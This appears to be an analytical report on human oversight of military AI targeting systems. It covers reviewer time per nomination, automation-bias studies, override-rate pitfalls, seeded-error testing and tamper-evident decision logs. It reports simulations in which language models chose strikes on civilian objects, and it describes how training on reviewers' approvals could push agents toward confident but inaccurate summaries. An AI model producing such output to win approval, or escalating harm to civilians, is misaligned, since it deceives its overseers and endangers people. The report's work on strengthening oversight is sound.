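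Reports from Gaza show the risk of guessing how closely people review AI output. Journalists initially reported that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system that searches databases of suspected combatants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that this was likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Such a threshold can matter more than how long any one officer spends reviewing a target, because it determines how much doubt a reviewer is supposed to tolerate.

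### How many minutes a reviewer might have

A reader can at least calculate how much time a given staff would have for each candidate by multiplying the number of reviewers by the minutes each one works, then dividing by the number of candidates.

If 20 reviewers each worked 10 hours a day and did nothing else, they would have 12,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes for each of Montgomery's 1,000 daily candidates. Five reviewers would have 3 minutes per candidate. Both numbers of reviewers are assumptions, because the Pentagon hasn't published its staffing. Twenty is plausible because about that many people ran the targeting cell in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, though they also did the cell's other work.

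Other assumptions change the result a lot. All the rows below use 1,000 candidates and 10-hour shifts.

| Assumption | Time available |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one for each candidate | 12 minutes per candidate |
| 5 reviewers, one for each candidate | 3 minutes per candidate |
| 20 reviewers, two of whom separately check each candidate | 6 minutes per candidate for each of the two |
| 20 reviewers, with 600 candidates vetted before the war that need only a 2-minute recheck | 27 minutes for each of the other 400 |
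| 20 reviewers, with the candidates in 200 batches of five related targets | 60 minutes per batch |
| One lawyer who must see every candidate | 36 seconds per candidate |

Earlier vetting could make the biggest difference, because analysts may have spent days on an air base years before anyone attacks it. A short recheck may then be enough, as long as it covers whether the base still matches its file. Reviewing targets in batches helps when they share evidence, such as five launchers at one site, but a single wrong assumption can then affect all five decisions. Adding a second reviewer leaves each person less time per candidate but gives another chance to catch a mistake. That chance is smaller if the second reviewer can see that the first has already approved.

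An average also overstates the time reviewers have for each candidate during busy hours. If 300 of the candidates arrive within one hour while all 20 reviewers are on duty, the reviewers have 4 minutes for each.

Dividing reviewers' time by strikes instead of candidates makes each review look much longer than it was, because reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. The 13,000 strikes in the 75 days between the start of the war and Stanley's testimony average about 170 a day, which would give 20 reviewers roughly 70 minutes for each. Reviewers would have had less time on the busiest days, such as the first, when more than 1,000 targets were hit.

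An officer might be able to read a nomination, open four or five of the reports behind it and look at a map in twelve minutes, but might only get through the summary and one picture in three. A three-minute review isn't necessarily reckless, because confirming a tank in an open field may take less time than that. The bicycle shop would have taken longer to check, since everything the agents wrote about it was consistent with a workshop.

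The calculation gives the time available for review, but reviewers may use less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for two warning signs in the records: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and review times that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, an officer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

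### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. The commander who approved the strike on the bicycle shop made an error of commission. If an agent had discarded the one report of a real workshop and nobody had looked for it, that would have been an error of omission.

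*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024) reports the best-known experiment in a military setting. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who described the 2023 changes to Directive 3000.09, ran it as a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

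They were especially likely to change it when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested. People who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging how far to trust it. The survey is now old, and the advice was only "friendly" or "enemy", so the task was more like checking a label on an image than reviewing a page of a language model's prose.

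In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test on 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the risk when it is wrong. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

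The result is encouraging for the military, with some reservations. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the gap but don't claim to have shown it. The cadets were also better at recognizing the aircraft in practice, getting 77 percent right against the public's 52 percent, although the analysis adjusts for this. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, and they weren't under fire or time pressure. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the comparison group barely reacted to that information. This finding seems useful for anyone who designs a review.

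Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust of AI was more common than undue trust. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. They write that they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of trials they report almost exactly matches the number expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If they did, the 45 percent includes many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They also acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from a participant's confidence in her first answer.

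The design couldn't test errors of omission, which may be the more important kind for AI agents that sift thousands of reports before a person sees anything.

### Experiments on reviewing agents

Newer studies more closely resemble the work of staff who review what an agent has done. After the pizza experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed another 12 people an agent's finished answer and asked whether it was correct. They tested three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a display organized around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often gave the reason that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

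The researchers then built a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, but their accuracy hardly improved. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface.

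The study had only 12 participants, so the true effects could be quite different, and looking up facts on the web isn't targeting. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt claims that faster review is better review. If a new Maven display cut the average review from 12 minutes to 6, officers might be finding the same errors in half the time, or they might just feel more confident. The Pentagon would have to measure accuracy separately to know which. The flowchart result is also a reason to be wary of a nomination that mostly describes how much work the agent did, such as how many reports it read and how many sensors it compared.

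*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what prompts people to check AI output. In the study, 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the standard checks didn't catch. The researchers tracked participants' eyes, pulse and clicks as well as their results.

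Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Many checked the code but ran generic checks or tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In interviews before the experiment, one user of such tools reported not looking at much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". Another described scrolling through YouTube while the agent ran.

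A wrong target nomination is usually a silent defect. It has coordinates, a picture and a plausible paragraph, just like a correct one, and no error message appears if the target is a civilian building. The experiment also suggests that an inspector shouldn't treat a record of many clicks and opened files as proof of a good review, because some participants who missed defects were also active. It would help to know whether the reviewer did something that could have revealed the error.

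Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest claim in this research, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. Over time, people who let software do the work also lose the skills to catch its mistakes. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

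This position paper reviews existing evidence and includes no new experiment. The evidence for inattention, which researchers have studied for decades in other kinds of automation, is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage from AI agents. Evidence for such damage comes partly from users' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, settings very different from a targeting officer's work.

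The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act and needs the user to follow a plan as it unfolds. This distinction is fair for an agent that moves a drone. It is less clear for an agent that only drafts a nomination, because the officer still gets a document to evaluate.

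Several of their remedies would suit a targeting cell. An analyst could look at images of a building and write down what she thinks it is before seeing the agent's answer. Supervisors could rotate reviewers before they tire, or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in test material to measure how often reviewers catch them. All take time, so a command that bought the software for speed may not like them.

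*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it involved cadets matching pictures of aircraft. A legislator therefore can't learn from public research how often an experienced targeting officer would catch a false nomination written by a language model.

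### The case that AI improves human judgment

The official argument is that AI does the tedious work and leaves people more room to think. Adm. Cooper said in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, that the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can ignore what doesn't matter and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The reasoning is sound. Stanley recalled in his testimony that before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Analysts that tired judge poorly, and software that flags the few minutes worth watching could leave them fresher for the decision.

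No published figure shows that commands spend the saved time on judgment. Cooper promised faster decisions as well as smarter ones. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN's Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs will have to make decisions in battle. A command under that pressure may well use the saved time to strike more targets.

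AI can also be right when people are wrong, so a rule that people should always trust their own judgment over the machine's would not prevent every mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly rejected that identification.

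There is some evidence that professionals resist automation bias better than the experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their field, and the bias was much weaker where experts in the other nine did realistic work. A targeting officer is more like these experts than the online workers, because she has expertise and a strong reason to care about the result. But her time pressure may be closer to that of the online workers, and four studies is a small sample.

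How good a reviewer needs to be also depends on the mistakes the software makes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Switching models may therefore greatly change what reviewers have to catch.

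Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models that newer ones have since overtaken, and none were adapted for military use, so the rates shouldn't be applied to Maven or Thunderforge. It is still worth testing whether current systems share one pattern. The models accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An officer who compares each new option with the previous one might not notice a rise like that, even if she reads every option carefully.

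## Interpreting override rates

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or materially change. If officers reject 50 of 1,000 target nominations, their override rate is 5 percent. An official could cite such a figure to show that reviewers sometimes reject AI outputs, which a phrase like "human judgment" doesn't show.

A web search and a news search found no published override rate for any US military generative AI program. Neither search covered individual reports from the Pentagon's test office, its AI office or the GAO, so one of those reports may contain a figure.

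The nearest thing to an override rate for a program is an anecdote. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. His override rate at that point was presumably close to zero. That is worrying, but the software may have been right each time, and one man's experience doesn't establish the rate for a whole program.

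### What counts as an override

A published override rate means little without its definition, because the same events can produce several accurate figures. In the invented bicycle-shop example, the commander saw three options and approved the second. If each option counts as an output, she turned down two of three, a rate of 67 percent. If the whole morning counts as one decision and taking any option counts as acceptance, the rate is 0 percent. If the agents listed their preferred option first and declining it counts as an override, the rate is 100 percent.

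Override rates also depend on which edits count as overrides. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in which language models drafted replies to patients, and reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. The override rate would be near 100 percent if every edit counted, but if only discarded drafts counted, every edited reply would be recorded as an acceptance. Researchers studying these drafts often measure how much of the text clinicians changed. That measure would work badly for target nominations, where changing one digit of a coordinate matters more than rewriting a paragraph. A better rule would count changes to the target, its location, the timing or the stated confidence, but not spelling corrections.

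An override rate depends on how unanswered outputs are counted. Suppose officers accept 550 of 1,000 nominations, reject 50 and never open the other 400 because the targets have moved. The override rate is 5 percent of all nominations, 8 percent of those that got an answer, or 45 percent if unanswered nominations count as rejections. Reporting the unanswered nominations separately is simplest. The rate also depends on how batches are counted. An officer who removes one launcher from a batch of five has overridden 20 percent of the items, but 100 percent of the decisions if the batch counts as one decision.

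The definition of an override has made a large difference to override rates in hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts. But the most common reason they gave was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 percent, and another 27.1 percent was "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended". In both cases, doctors dismissed the alert but said they would follow its advice. Not counting these responses as overrides would cut the rate to about 37 percent, assuming the percentages are shares of all overrides.

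### Why the rate alone proves little

Even a well-defined rate mixes together the quality of the software and the quality of the review. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and let *f* be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject. Then:

override rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The term *ps* covers wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and (1 − *p*)*f* covers correct outputs that they reject by mistake.

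Two targeting cells can have the same override rate even when their reviewers catch very different shares of the software's errors. In a hypothetical careful cell, 4 percent of the software's outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors and reject 1.5 percent of the correct outputs. The override rate is 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.015, or 5.04 percent. In a hypothetical lax cell, 20 percent of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 percent of the errors and reject 3.8 percent of the correct outputs. The override rate is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.038, also 5.04 percent.

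| Per 1,000 outputs | Careful cell | Lax cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers reject | 36 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accept | 4 | 180 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers reject | 14.4 | 30.4 |
| Override rate | 5.04% | 5.04% |

Both cells could truthfully announce that their people override the AI one time in twenty, but the careful cell lets 4 errors through and the lax cell 180. About 0.4 percent of the outputs that reach the commander are wrong in the careful cell, compared with 19 percent in the lax one.

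Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work gets more complex, because a decline may mean they have begun to give in. It may also mean the software has improved. If the software in the careful cell halves its error share to 2 percent, the override rate falls to about 3.3 percent and 2 errors per 1,000 get through. If the reviewers' detection rate halves to 45 percent instead, the override rate falls to about 3.2 percent and 22 errors per 1,000 get through.

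Overrides can be mistakes, so a high override rate isn't necessarily good either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) point out that a person improves on an AI system's recommendations only by following the correct ones and overriding the incorrect ones. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, a paper on restocking vending machines, that giving people full rights to override the software can make results worse. In a war, wrongly rejecting a target nomination might leave a missile launcher free to fire.

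The formula also counts all errors equally, whether the software misspelled a village's name or nominated a school as a target. In February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Iran, and Iranian state media reported that it killed at least 168 children. Lyngaas reports that some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* said at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven played a role. Neither report establishes that AI contributed. But an error that could lead to such a strike matters more than any number of misspellings, so a useful error rate has to separate errors by the harm they could do.

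### Finding out how often the software is wrong

To estimate *p*, someone outside the targeting cell has to take a random sample of outputs, including accepted ones, and check them without knowing what the reviewers decided. The checkers also need more time or better sources than the reviewers had, or they will probably make the same mistakes.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a similar exercise. Over two months, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 notes of patient visits. Physicians then evaluated 356 of the AI-generated notes, or 4.7 percent, for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might do if nobody corrected it. At 1,000 targeting candidates a day, checking the same share would mean 47 thorough reviews daily. That would be a heavy workload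 for analysts during a war, so a smaller daily sample over several weeks would be more realistic.

Small samples give imprecise estimates, though. If checkers find 4 errors in 100 random outputs, the best estimate of the error rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent.

The checkers should also sample what the agents discarded. An override rate covers only outputs that somebody saw, so the newspaper article about the bicycle shop would never have been counted in it. The 2026 review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts medical records from speech, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

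The same review reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a reduction of roughly 88 percent. This before-and-after comparison is far more informative than a count of edited notes, and it supports the view that human review can do a great deal of good. But it also takes time. In simulations of such systems, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

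### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Investigators can estimate the detection rate *s* from the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Once they have *p* and *s*, they can work out *f* from the override rate.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Real bombs and guns are rare in baggage, so the X-ray software at many airports inserts stored images of them into pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the inserted items, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Earlier studies reported rates from about 80 to 90 percent. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

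These scores depend on how realistic the test items are, because a screener who learns to spot fakes may score well and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the test images. The ratings imply that 34 percent of such images have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images in which the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray, but only 8 percent of images with a bag.

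A targeting cell would face the same problem. Officers would easily catch a nomination with coordinates in the sea, but that would reveal little about how they handle a less obvious case, such as a bicycle shop with suspicious deliveries. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes found in the independent sample, including plausible nominations that only one of the underlying reports contradicts.

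Results also depend on who runs the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has used undercover testers who try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that screeners at forty airports did worse when an outside contractor ran these tests than when local TSA staff did. At some airports it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. GAO's *Aviation Security* reported in 2016 that the earlier pass rates probably overstated actual performance, and that airports had for years sent in incomplete results from the inserted images.

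In undercover tests in 2015, Zenko writes, Homeland Security's own auditors got weapons and fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites an unnamed source who said a failure rate of 80 percent in the 2017 tests was "in the ballpark". These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88 percent detection rate in Europe, because undercover tests also involve equipment and procedures, and the airports were different. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a high score on planted images as proof that the whole checkpoint works. Likewise, a high score on seeded nominations wouldn't show that a targeting process catches its real errors.

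### What a perfect score leaves open

Reviewers who catch all 60 seeded errors in a test may still miss some errors. If their true miss rate were 5 percent, they would have about a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating how high the miss rate could be. After *n* trials without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 60 trials that is 5 percent.

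With the careful cell's software and 1,000 outputs a day, a 5 percent miss rate would let two errors through daily. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 1 percent, reviewers would have to catch all of about 300 seeded errors. One miss among 60 would raise the limit to about 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones and that the reviewers tested are typical. If the command picks its three best officers for the test, the result may not hold for other reviewers.

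### Splitting results by task and workload

An average override rate can hide large differences between clinical settings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology, though the emergency figure is based on only 75 alerts.

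The rheumatologists may have had a higher override rate because they see more patients who have taken these drugs for years, not because they were careless. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of alerts about patients who had previously had one of the drugs and only about 4 percent of the others. Similarly, a targeting cell that mostly rechecks well-documented air bases should have a different override rate from one that tracks moving launchers, even if both are equally careful.

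A military program would therefore need to separate translations from target nominations, deliberate from dynamic targeting, and quiet hours from busy ones. Workload may already have changed a lot. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the 20 reviewers assumed earlier had to check every target, their time per target would fall from 12 minutes to 2.4, and a detection rate measured at the slower pace cannot be assumed to hold at the faster one.

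Splitting the results also shrinks each sample. If investigators divide 60 seeded errors evenly among six combinations of task and workload, each gets ten, and catching all ten is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 26 percent. (The rule of three would give 30 percent, but it is a little too rough for samples this small.) Measuring each combination separately therefore requires many more seeded errors.

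### How far the civilian figures apply

Medicine has the largest published collection of override rates. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, and the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 to more than 90 percent. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar spread for a wider set of alerts, with evaluators judging 29.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate.

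Clinicians who override most alerts may be sensibly ignoring bad software or endangering patients, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers would also need to measure whether the overrides were appropriate, and they often don't. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, of which ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

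The hospital percentages shouldn't be applied to the military, because overrides have opposite effects in the two settings. A doctor who overrides an alert dismisses a warning and goes ahead with her own prescription, while an officer who overrides a nomination stops what the software proposed. Fatigue would therefore tend to raise the hospital rate and lower the military one, since tired doctors click past warnings and tired officers click "accept". In a targeting cell, an 80 percent override rate might instead mean that the software was close to useless.

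Errors are also harder to confirm in war. Airport staff can open a suspicious bag, and a pharmacist can check a prescription against guidelines, but analysts may never learn what a destroyed building was for. An independent team's answer would sometimes be only a better-informed opinion, so a program should report how many cases the team couldn't settle.

Planting errors in live targeting work would be dangerous. A baggage screener who misses a planted image of a gun lets no real gun through, but a false nomination that an officer accepts could move toward a strike. Commands should run these tests in exercises or on copies of old cases, or use software that reliably removes each planted nomination before it reaches anyone who can approve a strike. Exercises are safer, but officers who know they are in one may pay more attention than usual.

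Riz à Porta and colleagues also note that baggage screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they get used to answering that a bag is harmless. The same could well be true of targeting officers, who may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. If so, a test with far more errors than usual would overstate the share they catch on an ordinary day.

A staff that produces a handful of campaign plans a month will never have enough for a meaningful override rate. For a program like Thunderforge, investigators could plant errors in the assumptions and sources behind a plan, such as a port too shallow for its ships, and count how many the planners catch. A written account of what planners changed and why would probably be more useful than an override rate.

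### Targets for overrides and praise for speed

An override rate becomes less informative once a command uses it to judge its officers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Suppose a general, worried about rubber-stamping, orders the lax cell to reject at least 5 percent of nominations. The officers could comply by picking 50 of every 1,000 at random. On average they would catch 10 of the 200 errors and reject 40 correct nominations. They might do less harm by rejecting duplicates and targets that someone has already struck, but a reader still couldn't tell from the 5 percent rate whether anyone had checked the rest.

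There is also pressure to work through targets quickly. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about a thousand targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, someone working ten hours a day would have had about four minutes for each target. He said the benefit was making service members "50 times more productive than the adversary". Palantir sells the software, and Sankar gave no figure for how many of those targets were right.

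An officer who hears that kind of praise has a reason not to refuse a nomination, because each one she accepts adds to the total at once. Questioning one takes time and may add nothing.

Training can also lead the software to produce output that reviewers approve easily. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on its users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve confidently worded summaries that are quick to skim, training will favor such summaries, whether or not they are accurate. The override rate would then fall, and the supplier could present the decline as an improvement.

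A command that wants to evaluate its reviewers would do better to count both the seeded errors they catch and the correct nominations they refuse. It needs both counts because an officer could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, or avoid refusing any correct nomination by accepting everything. Officers might still learn to recognize the seeded cases, as some airport screeners did, so testers would have to keep writing new ones.

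## Checking what records are kept

A decision log records what the system showed, what the person saw and did, when, and why. A command can't calculate an override rate without a record of what the software proposed and what people did about it. Records matter even more after a bad decision, when an investigator has to work out how a particular building got onto a target list.

Logs vary a lot in detail. An official could truthfully claim that a system records every strike decision even if it stores only the target's number, the commander's name and the time she clicked "approve". That record would prove that a human was in the loop, but it wouldn't show why the software proposed the target or what the commander knew about it.

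### A log for one target

The log below covers the strike on the bicycle shop in the invented example.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model R, version 4.2, with its settings | Had testers approved this version? |
| Instructions | The targeting chief's request for workshops that could supply an attack on the port, plus the agents' standing instructions | Who decided what to look for, and in what words? |
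| Sources retrieved | 14 of the 5,000 reports mention the building. The agents used 13 and set aside a newspaper article as "irrelevant" at 02:14 | Did the system hold evidence against the target? |
| Intermediate steps | 02:31, sends a drone for a second look. 03:10, flags the building as lead 27. 04:02, nominates it. 04:05, ranks it second | At which step did the mistake happen? |
| Options shown and discarded | Three options shown. Seven lower-ranked nominations and 30 other leads not shown | What else could the commander have chosen? |
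| Who viewed what, and for how long | Commander, option summary, 4 minutes. Lawyer, the same summary, 3 minutes. Nobody opened the reports | How closely did anyone review it? |
| Edits | A planner moved the strike from 09:00 to 09:30 | Did people change anything important? |
| Decision | Commander approves option 2 and rejects options 1 and 3 | Who decided? |
| Reason | "Strongest evidence, fewest people nearby" | What did she believe when she decided? |
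| Time | Approval at 07:52, weapon release at 09:31 | How long did anyone have to stop it? |

The entry for the newspaper article would help an investigator most. It shows that the headquarters had evidence of a bicycle shop and that an agent discarded it at 02:14, before any person saw it. If the agents had logged only the 13 reports they used, all of which fit a drone workshop, the investigator might conclude that nobody could have known about the bicycle shop.

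The log also helps the command fix the right thing. If the article never reached the headquarters, the staff need better collection. If an agent discarded it, the engineers need to change how the agents filter. If the article was on the commander's screen and she ignored it, the problem is in the review.

A log of what the agents discard can take up little storage. If the command also keeps the reports themselves, the log needs only each report's number and a few words about it, which makes a small file even for 5,000 reports.

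### What even a full log can't show

The model generated the label "irrelevant", and that label may not be why the agent discarded the article. The agent may have discarded it because it was in a dialect the model handles badly. A language model computes its output from billions of numbers that nobody can simply read as reasons. When the software prompts it for an explanation, it generates a plausible one by the same process as any other text. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an investigator more evidence, but that reasoning can leave out a factor that changed the result.

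An investigator can test the agent's stated reason by changing one part of the input at a time. If the agent keeps the article when given an English translation, the dialect was probably the problem. The commander's typed reason may also be incomplete or thought of afterwards, but an investigator can question her and her staff about it.

Tests like this require running the model again, and a second run may produce a different answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from several likely ones. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how computers process batches of requests can change the output. Agents make the differences larger, because one changed search term can bring up different reports, which lead to different searches.

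The investigator should therefore repeat the run many times. If the agents discard the article in 95 of 100 runs, they have a consistent flaw that has probably affected other targets. If they discard it in only 3, the command was unlucky, and a second independent run each night might be a good safeguard. Neither result shows what happened on the original night, so reruns can't replace the original log.

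Reruns also need the same model, settings, instructions and documents, and the agent's memory from before the run. The model may no longer be available. According to a 2026 CSIS explainer, Anthropic's models had powered Maven Smart System's language features up to that point, and President Trump had ordered agencies to move away from Claude within six months. An investigator who wanted to repeat a Maven task from February 2026 might find that the Pentagon had removed the model, unless someone had kept a copy for reruns.

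### Records in different hands

No single organization is likely to hold the whole log. The model's supplier knows how it trained each version, the platform company's software can record what users searched for and what their screens showed, and the command has the orders and the lawyer's advice. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it couldn't fill in the log's instructions field. CSIS reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has also produced computer-vision models for Maven, so a fourth organization might hold the history of a label that a model assigned to a truck.

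These records are useful together only if an investigator can match them. In the invented example, the same building is lead 27, the second-ranked nomination and option 2, and the aircrew probably has another number for it. If the platform's clock is also five minutes ahead of the command's, the commander might appear to have approved the strike before her lawyer had read the summary. Using one target number for the building in every system and setting the clocks to a common time would prevent most of this confusion, but the records still wouldn't include what the commander and her lawyer said to each other in person.

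### Retention, tampering and access

Retention rules determine whether the log still exists when someone asks for it. If a system deleted its logs after 90 days, a log from 28 February would be gone by the end of May, and investigations often take longer than that. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, the military opened an investigation in March but hadn't released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. A sensible rule would suspend deletion as soon as anyone credibly alleges civilian harm. It should also cover discarded leads, since a staff short of storage would probably delete those first.

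Anyone relying on the log also needs to know whether someone has changed it. One common method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the command should regularly send the latest one to an outside office, such as an inspector general's. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. It also can't show that an entry was true to begin with, or that the software recorded everything it should have.

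The people who keep a system running often have access to its logs. Palantir employs former senior military officials, some of whom have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters and help keep Maven working there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. It isn't improper for a supplier to maintain its own product, and the article doesn't suggest that anyone has altered a log. But after a mistake, both the supplier and the command have an interest in what the log shows, so an inspector should ask who can read it, who can delete entries, and whether the system records those actions.

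Access doesn't have to be the same for everyone. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* concerns a different attack, in which an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. The Army briefed families on the investigation but hasn't made its report of nearly 400 pages public, and the copy that CBS News saw was heavily redacted. Similarly, investigators could get a full decision log and people without clearances a shorter version.

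### What public sources state about the three programs

CSIS's explainer is the most detailed of the public accounts of Maven's language tools cited here, and it draws partly on unpublished Palantir documentation. It describes what the tools do but not what records they keep. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that work with an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build, test and release functions that run on language models, without writing code.

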